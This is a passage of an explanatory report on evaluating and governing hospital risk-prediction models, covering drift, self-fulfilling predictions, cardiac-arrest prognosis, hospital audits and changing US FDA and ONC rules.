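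The researchers suspect missing blood tests were part of the cause. The model uses test results from the previous 180 days, and the share of visits with no recent test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without recent tests and 14.0% for visits with them. A missing test often means that the doctor saw no reason to order one, as with kidney tests in the pneumonia data, but during the pandemic it could also mean that a sick patient was afraid to come in.

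These averages imply that the mean predicted risk would have been about 11.8% instead of 11.0% if the share of visits without tests had stayed at 17.7%. The mean was 13.2% before the pandemic, so the increase in visits without tests accounts for roughly a third of the drop. Patients who had some tests may have had fewer than usual, and the move to phone and video appointments may also have contributed, since those patients had slightly lower scores. The study could not rule out an unrecorded change in how ill the patients were.

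This is an example of drift. Penn's model had not changed, but a missing value in the record no longer meant what it did when the model was trained.

### How a hospital can detect drift

A hospital that watched only the AUROC could have missed the problem. The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that neither overall discrimination nor calibration declined markedly. If missing data reduced every patient's estimated risk by a third, the AUROC would not change, but a patient at 12% would fall to 8% and drop off the list. An average shortfall of about two percentage points is also easy to overlook in a calibration check of all patients, but it can take those just above 10% off the list.

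Counting missed deaths is the most direct check, but the hospital has to wait 180 days to learn whether each patient died, so it could not calculate sensitivity for visits in June 2020 until December. Staff can track the share of visits flagged, the average score and the share of missing test results every week. A sudden change in any of these gives staff a reason to investigate before the deaths are known, though it doesn't prove that the model is failing, because the patients may be healthier.

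PPV can change while sensitivity holds steady. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million people to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the PPV fell from 18.3% for 2016 scores to 14.3% for 2020 scores. The researchers estimated that this drift meant 18,288 more false positives.

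The outcome becoming rarer can explain almost all of the fall in PPV. The share of veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the health service still flagged the 10% with the highest scores, as it does however many are at high risk. If the model identified the same proportion of cases as before, the PPV should fall to about 14.5% (18.3% × 2.97/3.76). That proportion, the model's sensitivity, did stay close to 48%. Retraining the model to rank veterans better would therefore not have addressed the main cause of the fall.

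The remedy therefore depends on what has changed. Penn could have temporarily lowered its threshold or asked clinicians to review patients with no recent tests. Parikh and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider retraining such models. But Penn's scores began returning to normal in late 2020, and a model retrained on a few unusual months might have learned temporary patterns.

### Pressure towards less treatment

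Hospitals and insurers can save money when dying patients receive less treatment, so critics have reason to ask whom these predictions serve. Penn LDI's *How Machine Learning Based Nudges Can Improve Cancer Care* notes that a Medicare payment scheme for cancer care required medical practices to do end-of-life planning. Cornell Policy Review's *Forecasting Mortality* warns that a risk score in a patient's chart can influence how clinicians interpret symptoms and which treatments they prioritize.

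Penn's program reduces this danger by telling clinicians that the listed patients "may benefit" from a conversation. The trial papers' descriptions of the list do not mention the predicted risk. Use of intensive care and hospices also changed little, which is some evidence that clinicians did not generally withdraw treatment. In Tennessee, 31.1% of patients with automatic referrals died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7% of the others, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference.

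These findings are reassuring, but the Penn trial did not measure whether patients received the care they wanted. A fall in late chemotherapy is good only if patients chose to stop rather than feeling pushed to. Researchers also identify late chemotherapy by counting back from the date of death, which doctors don't know when they decide on treatment. To answer the critics, a hospital would need to record what patients wanted and compare it with the care they received.

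### Errors for particular groups

A model can have good overall sensitivity but perform worse in some groups. Penn's model ranked patients very well overall, with an AUROC of 0.89, but this ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across cancer types. Black patients made up 19% of the 43,274 patients in the test data for *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, but 25% of those who died. A model that underestimated their risk would miss many people who needed a conversation about the end of life.

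Manz and colleagues reply that the program increased conversations in every subgroup they examined. The increase was larger among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, from 0.9% of visits to 5.2%. The prompts may have helped correct clinicians' habit of raising the subject less often with these patients. However, the increase in conversations does not show whether the model missed deaths equally often in each group.

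The pandemic findings suggest a problem that could also occur in ordinary years. If missing tests lower a patient's score, the model may underestimate the risk of death for people who have trouble reaching a clinic, much as the care-management score underestimated how sick patients with low medical spending were. A hospital could check this by comparing the model's sensitivity between patients with many recorded tests and patients with few.

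### Whether to tell patients

Penn's ethics board waived patients' consent for the trial because it considered the risk minimal. Hospitals also often use such systems outside research without telling patients. In *Patients aren’t being told about the AI systems advising their care*, Robbins and Brodwin (2020) found that doctors, executives and developers saw little value in raising the subject, worried that it would take time away from steps that could help the patient, and stressed that doctors make the decisions.

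That defence is stronger for a reminder to talk than for a decision about treatment. But patients may find out anyway. Justin Sanders, a palliative care physician in Boston, told STAT that silence could "undermine trust in what we're trying to do". A patient who learned months later that software had prompted a frank talk about death might reasonably wonder what else it had influenced.

Telling patients that software helps staff decide when to discuss the end of life is different from telling them their predicted risk. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, a 2025 interview study, the trainee doctors believed that patients should choose whether to hear how long they might have left. Some feared that knowing could harm patients, especially early in an illness.

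A clinic could tell all its patients about the software in advance and give a prognosis only to those who ask. The doctor would also have to explain what being flagged means. About two thirds of flagged patients in the Penn study were still alive when it ended, so telling a patient that the software predicted he would die would be frightening and, for most of those flagged, wrong.

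## Predictions that come true because staff act on them

If doctors withheld treatment because of a high score from Penn's model, the prediction would be self-fulfilling, because withholding treatment would help cause the death. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can cause deaths in this way while its AUROC stays the same or improves. A prediction is self-defeating if it leads staff to prevent the event, so a useful alert can look like a false alarm.

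### Twenty more deaths and a higher AUROC

In an invented hospital, doctors treat all 200 patients with a certain illness. Of the 100 patients in group A, 80 survive, and of the 100 in group B, 40 survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts 80% survival for A and 40% for B. The hospital then decides to withhold treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%, because the treatment is gruelling and doctors think it is futile for such patients. The next 200 patients are just like the first, but only 20 of those in group B survive.

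| | Everyone treated | Group B untreated | Group B untreated, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors in group B | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted survival in group B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At first there are 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which make 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model gives the survivor the better prediction in 4,800 pairs and gives both patients the same prediction in 4,000, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 6,800/9,600, or 0.71. Under the new rule, 20 more patients die, so there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 6,400 of these correctly and ties 3,200, for an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC rises because the rule has widened the difference in death rates between patients with the better prediction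 and those with the worse one.

A calibration check would reveal the change only until the model is retrained. In the first year of the rule, the model predicts 40% survival for group B, but only 20% survive. Staff might reasonably take this for drift and retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model predicts 20% survival and 20% survive, so it passes both tests and gives doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment. If the hospital trains only on recent records, the data no longer include any treated patients from group B, so they can't show that treatment worked.

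### The first theorem

In the simplest version of the proof, X is a patient's group (0 or 1) and Y is 1 if the patient survives. Y₁ is the outcome the patient would have with treatment, and Y₀ the outcome without it. The model f(x) gives the predicted chance of survival in group x, and doctors treat patients whose prediction exceeds a threshold λ:

π_new(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

Here π_new is the new treatment policy, and π_old is the policy before the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model self-fulfilling if

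AUROC(π_new) ≥ AUROC(π_old)

and harmful to group x if

P_new(Y = 1 | X = x) < P_old(Y = 1 | X = x)

which means that fewer patients in the group survive under the new policy than under the old one.

A model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful when the old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the groups, and the share of patients in each group stays the same. Under these conditions, the model is always self-fulfilling if doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment makes neither group worse. It is also harmful if the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it, as group B would have.

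The proof works because only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. If the group with the worse outlook does even worse, the gap widens and the AUROC rises. This can happen however accurate the model was on past patients, so a high AUROC in external validation gives no assurance that acting on the model will help.

A rise in the AUROC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

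| Whom doctors treat under the new policy | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to judge a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper trial, and they advise against relying on it for new models. Few real hospitals fit its assumptions, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and most scores take more than two values. The researchers have not yet extended the proof to such cases.

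Simulations of hospitals with two patient groups and a range of ordinary treatment effects produced harmful, self-fulfilling models without any extreme assumptions. In some of these models, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how common the problem is.

The paper's example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a rule that reserves treatment for those with the longest expected survival excludes them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the rule would withhold it from the patients it would help most. The example is hypothetical, though doctors do use some scores for a similar purpose. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. The paper offers no evidence that this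 score has harmed anyone.

### A model that stays calibrated

The second theorem concerns calibration. The change in a group's survival is the change in its treatment multiplied by the effect of that treatment:

P_new(Y = 1 | x) − P_old(Y = 1 | x) = [π_new(x) − π_old(x)] × [P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)]

For group B this is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20), or −0.20. If the model's prediction for a group was right before the hospital used it and is still right afterwards, the left side must be zero, so one of the brackets on the right must be zero too. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to its survival. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the outcome it predicts.

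Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proof requires that the model fits the past data perfectly, and that the mix of patients and how they respond to treatment or the lack of it stay the same. Each score must also belong to only one group. If a predicted survival of 40% instead covered two groups of 50 patients, and withholding treatment lowered survival to 20% in one and raised it to 60% in the other, overall survival would still be 40%. The model would look perfectly calibrated, even though withholding treatment had caused ten more deaths in the first group and prevented ten in the second.

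A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions, although the researchers conclude otherwise. If doctors stopped giving radiotherapy to patients whom it did not help, survival would not change, but those patients would avoid the side effects. A model can also improve something other than the outcome it predicts. Penn uses its model's predictions of death to prompt conversations that are not meant to prevent death, so good calibration after deployment would not count against the model.

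The theorem is more useful for an alert meant to save lives. If such an alert predicts deaths as accurately after a year of use as it did before, the hospital should check whether staff's responses are helping patients. But real calibration is never perfect, and a modest benefit could be too small to detect.

Retraining also shifts the "before" period to one in which the rule is already in use. In the invented hospital, the retrained model is calibrated on records from that period and stays calibrated the following year. The theorem therefore implies that the retrained model has changed nothing. This is correct, because the first model had already caused the harm.

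### Useful alerts that look like false alarms

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts readmission. A high predicted risk can lead staff to give a patient extra help after discharge, and the patient then stays at home, contrary to the prediction.

In the invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, the model flagged 168 patients, 24 of whom would develop sepsis, and missed another 16 who would. Suppose early treatment prevents sepsis in 12 of those 24. The records now show 12 correct alerts and 156 false ones. PPV falls from 14% to 7%, and sensitivity from 60% (24 of 40) to 43% (12 of 28). Both measures fall even though the model is just as good as before and its alerts have spared 12 people from sepsis.

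Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with patient data and a published hospital model. They changed the records as if some flagged patients had received an extra treatment that prevented some of the bad outcomes. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. It fell below 0.5 because, if treatment rescues every flagged patient, the only bad outcomes left are in patients the model gave low scores. No real treatment works that well, so 0.24 is an extreme case, but smaller falls are plausible. A hospital that saw such a fall might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

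Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility could help explain the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, but it is unlikely to explain much of them. The model flagged 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. For its true sensitivity to have been 60%, its alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases, or two thirds of all the cases flagged, including those prevented. Any vendor can claim that its model's sensitivity looks low because the alerts prevented cases, so a hospital should ask how many prevented cases that explanation would require.

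### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

The best-documented real example involves doctors' own predictions rather than software. Many people whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors use examinations, scans and brain recordings to judge whether they will wake. If the outlook seems hopeless, the family and doctors may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a retrospective study, found that almost all deaths from brain injury followed withdrawal of care. It also found that doctors had limited treatment early for about a third of patients with an indeterminate prognosis.

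Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how many patients left comatose by cardiac arrest might have recovered. Of 2,391 at one Pittsburgh centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. The researchers included deaths from organ failure and repeat arrest because doctors might have held back treatment in those cases too. The share of patients with the potential to recover was 26% if all 1,431 would have died anyway, and 86% if all of them would have recovered.

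To narrow that range, the team asked 38 international experts to review the cases in groups of three or four. In 64% of the cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 16% of the cases, every expert in the group thought so.

The 64% is less alarming than it sounds, because a case counted if just one expert in the group was optimistic, and the threshold was only a 1% chance. In 86% of the cases, every expert put the chance below 10%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and most had presumably trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so their own pessimism may be partly self-fulfilling. The study is reasonable evidence that some patients lost a chance of recovery, but it can't show how many would have survived.

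Patients who stay on life support provide a better test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days. They excluded anyone whose life support was withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 patients had recovered well, but none of the 16 with two or more bad signs in the second week had. Larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where withdrawal is rare or did not occur, also found no false predictions when two recommended tests agreed.

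Single early signs were less reliable. Of the 29 patients who recovered and were tested in the first week, five (17%) had lacked normal eye reflexes. One patient with two bad signs that week also recovered. There were no errors in the second week, but with only 33 recoveries in the study, the true error rate could still be about 10%.

The German study also leaves out 39 patients whose life support was withdrawn early. Goetze and colleagues point out that these patients had test results at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care. That comparison is reassuring only if the tests mean the same thing in both groups, which is part of what the study was meant to check.

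These findings fit with Elmer's. Careful testing over two weeks seems to identify patients who will not recover, but clinicians make many decisions much sooner. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37.

Clinical trials in this field now try to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Under the protocol of the TEMP-CARE trial, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors must wait for a formal assessment at 72 hours before withdrawing life support because they expect a poor outcome. An outside physician makes that assessment but gives no recommendation on withdrawal. The delay means that patients who will never wake spend extra days in intensive care, and their families wait longer.

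None of these studies shows a hospital's software causing deaths in this way. That may be partly because few people have looked. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that researchers who study the ethics of algorithms have given much attention to bias and little to predictions that influence outcomes.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

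One remedy is to give doctors predictions they can use to compare treatment options. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate the patient's risk under each option, P(Y₁ = 1 | x) and P(Y₀ = 1 | x), instead of a single risk.

In the invented hospital, such a model would give group B a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without. Suppose the figures for group A are 80% and 75%. If the hospital could treat only 100 patients and chose group A because its predicted survival is higher, 100 people would survive in total (80 in A and 20 in B). If it treated group B instead, 115 would survive (75 in A and 40 in B).

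Most models can't provide these figures, and van Geloven and colleagues describe how three common methods go wrong. The first is to ignore treatment, which is why the pneumonia models linked asthma to a lower risk. Similarly, the developers of QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins, ignored statins that patients started during follow-up. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people later took statins, and that score may lead the doctor not to prescribe them.

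Adding treatment as another variable does not solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers it to 11%. The estimate is higher with tablets because doctors prescribe them to people who have had high blood pressure, not because the tablets cause heart disease. The model does not include that diagnosis.

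Developers can also train the model only on patients who had the treatment, but doctors selected those patients, who may differ from those who weren't treated. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, found that all 58 studies included only patients who had received it. The main stated aim of 11 of them was to help decide which new patients should start ECMO.

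Estimating both risks takes more data and stronger assumptions. Randomised trials give the most reliable estimates, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients a hospital sees. With ordinary records, developers need to know every important reason why doctors treated one patient and not another, and they can't test whether they have found them all. In the invented hospital, they could not estimate the risk without treatment from the records at all, because doctors had treated everyone. It is much easier to state which treatment a prediction assumes. A label such as "risk of death under usual hospital care" would at least warn a doctor who was thinking of sending the patient home.

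### Choosing at random who gets the score

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to give it to some staff but not others. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) treats access to a score as a policy that an institution can vary, so researchers can compare decisions made with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to have the model or not, then compares their patients' outcomes. In the invented hospital, such a trial would show 20 more deaths per 200 patients when caregivers had the model, regardless of any change in the AUROC.

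Randomising by caregiver or ward also stops a doctor from applying what she learns from one patient's alert to a patient without an alert. However, these trials are slow and need many wards. Their findings also apply only to the model and staff response that were tested, so a hospital that later retrains the model or changes what staff do after an alert can't assume that the result still holds.

A hospital can also keep hiding the scores of a small random sample of patients from staff after the trial ends. The model still scores these patients, so the hospital can check whether it continues to predict well. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff depend on a model, patients whose scores are hidden may get worse care.

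That objection is serious. If 4% of inpatients develop sepsis and the model catches 60% of them, measuring that sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points takes around 370 cases, or some 9,200 patients with hidden scores. About 220 of those patients would develop sepsis after an alert that nobody saw. A sample of 500 patients would put far fewer people at risk, but it would include only about 20 cases, and the estimate could be off by more than 20 points. Hiding scores is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the alerts help, which is also when the hospital can learn the most from it.

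### Monitoring outcomes and correcting for treatment

A hospital that does not randomise can still track patient outcomes. In the invented hospital, counting deaths by group would reveal that survival in group B had halved, which the AUROC does not show. But other changes can also affect outcomes, as in the before-and-after studies of deterioration alerts. Ansari and colleagues add that outcomes may fail to improve because staff distrust an accurate model or because no effective treatment exists.

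They propose estimating how many events the alerts prevented and adding them back. If D is the event, A is an alert and CE is the model's effect on the overall chance of the event, then

corrected PPV = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the hospital with 1,000 inpatients, the alerts prevented 12 cases, so CE is −0.012. The observed PPV is 12/168, or 7%, and P(A) is 0.168. The formula adds 7 points to this PPV, giving the original 14%.

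It is hard to establish that the alerts prevented 12 cases, because the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works from records in which doctors chose whom to treat. If half of the 168 alerts led to a treatment the patient would not otherwise have had, an error of 10 percentage points in the estimated effect of that treatment would move the corrected PPV by 5 points, to 9% or 19%. The method recovered the right figures in simulations with a million patients, but the researchers knew how the simulated data had been generated.

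The method also assumes that a model affects only the patients it flags, so it misses any harm to patients whom staff watch less closely because they got no alert. It handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes scores that software keeps recalculating, such as Epic's.

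## What hospitals check before and after switching a model on, and what the rules require

Few hospitals can run a randomised trial before they switch on a risk score, so patients depend mainly on the hospital's own checks. American hospitals will have less information for these checks from December 28, 2026, when federal certification rules will stop requiring vendors of electronic records to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools.

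### Stanford's review

Stanford Health Care has published its procedure for judging whether a proposed model is fair, useful and reliable, called a FURM assessment. Its data science team assesses the model, and the health system then decides whether to go ahead. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* describes three stages of review. Reviewers first ask what the tool is for and why the hospital wants it, then how it would fit into staff's work, and finally what effect it would have. They also ask whether anyone has tested the model for safety in a similar setting, whether it raises ethical objections, and whether the hospital can afford to keep it running.

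In 2024 the Stanford team published its assessments of six proposed tools. Two had moved on to planning and implementation. Stanford may have postponed some of the other four rather than rejected them, so the figures do not give a rejection rate.

FURM sets no minimum accuracy. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework* treats this as a gap and proposes its own measure, for language models in public health. A universal minimum would be hard to defend for risk scores, because the accuracy a hospital needs depends on what staff do after an alert. But without a minimum set in advance, a committee that has spent months on a tool may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. A hospital could avoid both problems by asking clinicians before the test at what level of risk they would act, then requiring a positive net benefit at that level.

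### How many patients staff can reach

According to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a FURM assessment covers the model's predictions, the clinical protocol that turns them into decisions, and frontline staff's capacity to act. The usual accuracy measures leave out capacity. For example, *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* notes that using the AUROC assumes staff can act on every prediction, when a nursing team may be able to act on only a few a day. It recommends judging a model by its performance on the patients it ranks highest.

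In the invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, the model flags 168 patients, 24 of whom have sepsis. Suppose nurses have time to check only 50. If they take the alerts in no particular order, they will find about 7 of the 24. That is 18% of the hospital's 40 sepsis cases, although the model's sensitivity is 60%. If they check the 50 patients with the highest scores, and one in five has sepsis, they will find 10. Lowering the alert threshold would not help, because the nurses already have more alerts than they can check. With enough staff to check everyone flagged, they would find all 24.

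Stanford runs simulations of this kind before it deploys a tool. They cost little, and *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* notes that if the projected gains are too small, a department can drop the tool before spending more time on it.

### What an audit of two models found

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Stanford researchers also give a detailed audit of two models that prompt end-of-life conversations, one from Epic and one that Stanford built. Waiting for deaths would have taken years, so the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a set period, and counted the patient as a positive case if the clinician said no.

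| | Epic model | Stanford model |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital medicine: patients flagged | 11% | 38% |
| Hospital medicine: sensitivity | 20% | 69% |
| Hospital medicine: observed cases per predicted case | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Inpatient oncology: patients flagged | 21% | 75% |
| Inpatient oncology: sensitivity | 27% | 89% |
| Inpatient oncology: observed cases per predicted case | 3.0 | 1.7 |

Both models had a PPV of at least 76% in every setting where the auditors tested them, and both underestimated the number of positive cases. In hospital medicine, the Stanford model flagged about three and a half times as many patients as Epic's and caught proportionally more cases, so its extra alerts were about as accurate. Its 89% sensitivity in oncology is less impressive because it flagged 75% of patients there, and flagging that many at random would have caught about 75% of the cases.

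The audit measured the model's agreement with clinicians, who often overestimate how long patients will live. A model could therefore score well by making the same errors, or score lower for correctly flagging a patient whose death would surprise clinicians. The audit is a useful check before deployment, but it does not replace a later comparison with actual deaths.

The models performed equally well for men and women, but both had lower sensitivity for Hispanic or Latino men whose race was recorded as "Other". A hospital that checked sex, race and ethnicity separately could miss such a gap. The audit took 115 person-hours, about three weeks' work for one person, over 8 to 10 months. Poor demographic records and difficulty accessing data were the main obstacles to doing such audits routinely.

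### From past records to a switch-off rule

Hospitals can catch different faults by testing in stages. *Beyond generalist AI*, a paper on models for transplant patients, recommends starting with past records, in time order and with the same missing information that doctors would have faced. It then recommends silent trials and studies of the effect on care, followed by monitoring for drift. The table applies a similar sequence to ward alerts.

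| Step | Question | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on local past records | Does the model rank patients and estimate risk well here? | Poor ranking, wrong risk numbers, gaps between patient groups | Data that arrive late on a live ward; harm from withholding usual care |
| Silent running | Does it work on live data, and how many alerts would staff get? | Missing inputs, too many alerts, alerts that come after treatment | How staff respond |
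| Limited release | What do staff do with the alerts? | Ignored alerts, delays, extra work | Rare harms, and harms on other kinds of ward |
| Monitoring | Does the model still work, and how are patients doing? | Drift, missing data, a growing alert burden | Harm or benefit that the accuracy figures hide |
| Switch-off rule | When must the hospital stop? | Slow reactions to a known fault | Faults that nobody measures |

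The asthma fault in the pneumonia models would pass the first two steps, because asthmatics would go on receiving prompt treatment throughout both.

A silent run has to last long enough to include a fair number of cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs around 92 patients with sepsis. If 4% of inpatients develop sepsis, the run has to include about 2,300 inpatients. A hospital with 250 admissions a week would reach that number in about nine weeks, but one with 25 a week would need nearly two years. Measuring sensitivity just as precisely in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients would take ten times as long. Small hospitals may have to pool their results with similar hospitals.

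During the run, the hospital should record when each patient's score reached the alert threshold and when staff first ordered tests or antibiotics. Otherwise it could count an alert as a success when the alert only confirmed what the doctor already suspected.

The wards chosen for a limited release can also affect whether it reveals harm. In the kidney-alert trial, deaths were higher with the alert only at the two non-teaching hospitals, so a pilot at a teaching hospital would not have shown the increase. A hospital that chooses the first wards at random can also compare their patients with those on wards that don't have the model yet.

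*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) calls testing at a single point in time necessary but insufficient. It describes a language-model assistant that works inside the health record. Engineers have to test each change to the assistant in a controlled experiment before deploying it. For a risk score, the hospital would similarly do a new silent run whenever the vendor retrains the model. A new alert threshold needs less testing, since the hospital can usually work out its effect from stored scores.

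A hospital can use net benefit to decide when to switch a model off. If clinicians would act at a risk of 10%, alerts with a PPV below 10% do more harm than good, so the hospital might suspend them after a month below that level. But chance alone would sometimes trigger this rule. If the true PPV were 14%, the measured PPV would fall below 10% in about one month in twenty with 168 alerts a month, and in more than one month in four with 17 alerts a month.

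A useful alert can also fail this test by helping clinicians prevent the events it predicts. It is therefore safer to investigate a low PPV urgently, and to shut the model down automatically only for clear faults, such as a broken data feed, or for signs that patients are coming to harm.

### How many hospitals test their models

In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* based on survey answers from 2,425 American hospitals. They found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals had models from their health record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. So about one in four of the surveyed hospitals used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

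Hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test their models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models. Those that do buy one will often have fewer staff and patients to check it with than other hospitals.

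Hospitals also tested models for outpatient follow-up and billing less often than those for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Administrative models may get less testing because they seem less risky, even though the care-management score that underestimated Black patients' illness was a tool for choosing outpatients. Of the hospitals with models, 79% used them to choose outpatients for follow-up.

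A later federal survey by Chang and colleagues, published by ASTP (2025), found that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy in 2024. Most had also checked for bias and monitored models after launch, though fewer did so for all or most of their models. Part of the rise from 61% may reflect the wording, since Nong's figure covers only tests on a hospital's own data. Neither survey shows how good the tests were, so a hospital that calculated one AUROC could give the same answer as one that ran a model silently for six months.

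### When the FDA treats software as a medical device

The FDA reviews medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision software from that category. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) summarises the law's four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

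FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends meeting the last condition with a plain-language description of the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs, logic, supporting data and known limits. The clinician also needs to know if patient information is missing.

Time-critical use can also bring software under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A doctor who has minutes to act cannot review much. A sepsis alert is therefore more likely to need clearance than Penn's weekly list of cancer patients, and Bayesian Health obtained clearance for its alert.

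The FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed some of its earlier positions. In 2022, the agency generally considered software that offered a single recommendation a device. Now it will use "enforcement discretion" when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency still considers this software a device but does not intend to enforce the requirements. It applies the same policy to certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

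Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that its conditions went beyond the law and held back useful software. FDA commissioner Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual for the FDA to make changes this large without first asking for public comment.

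### The disclosures that vendors will no longer have to make

Another part of the health department, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies software for medical records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. These include who built and funded it, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed in tests, and how the developer would maintain it. Officials call these disclosures a model card. Vendors also had to manage the risks of their tools.

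In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping both duties (Federal Register, 2025). It reported vendors' view that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. It also said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened any of it, or that the disclosures had led a hospital to test an algorithm on local data or remove a bad one. ONC also cited a presidential order to review rules linked to the previous administration's AI policy.

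Most commenters opposed the proposal to remove the disclosures, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that the disclosures were mainly for the staff who buy and oversee software, not for clinicians. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to nutrition labels in a February letter. ONC finalised the change anyway. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule was published on October 28, 2026, and takes effect on December 28.

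The objections had some influence on the wider rule. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC kept the basic requirements for privacy, security and usability. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic health records, welcomed several of the final changes but did not mention model cards.

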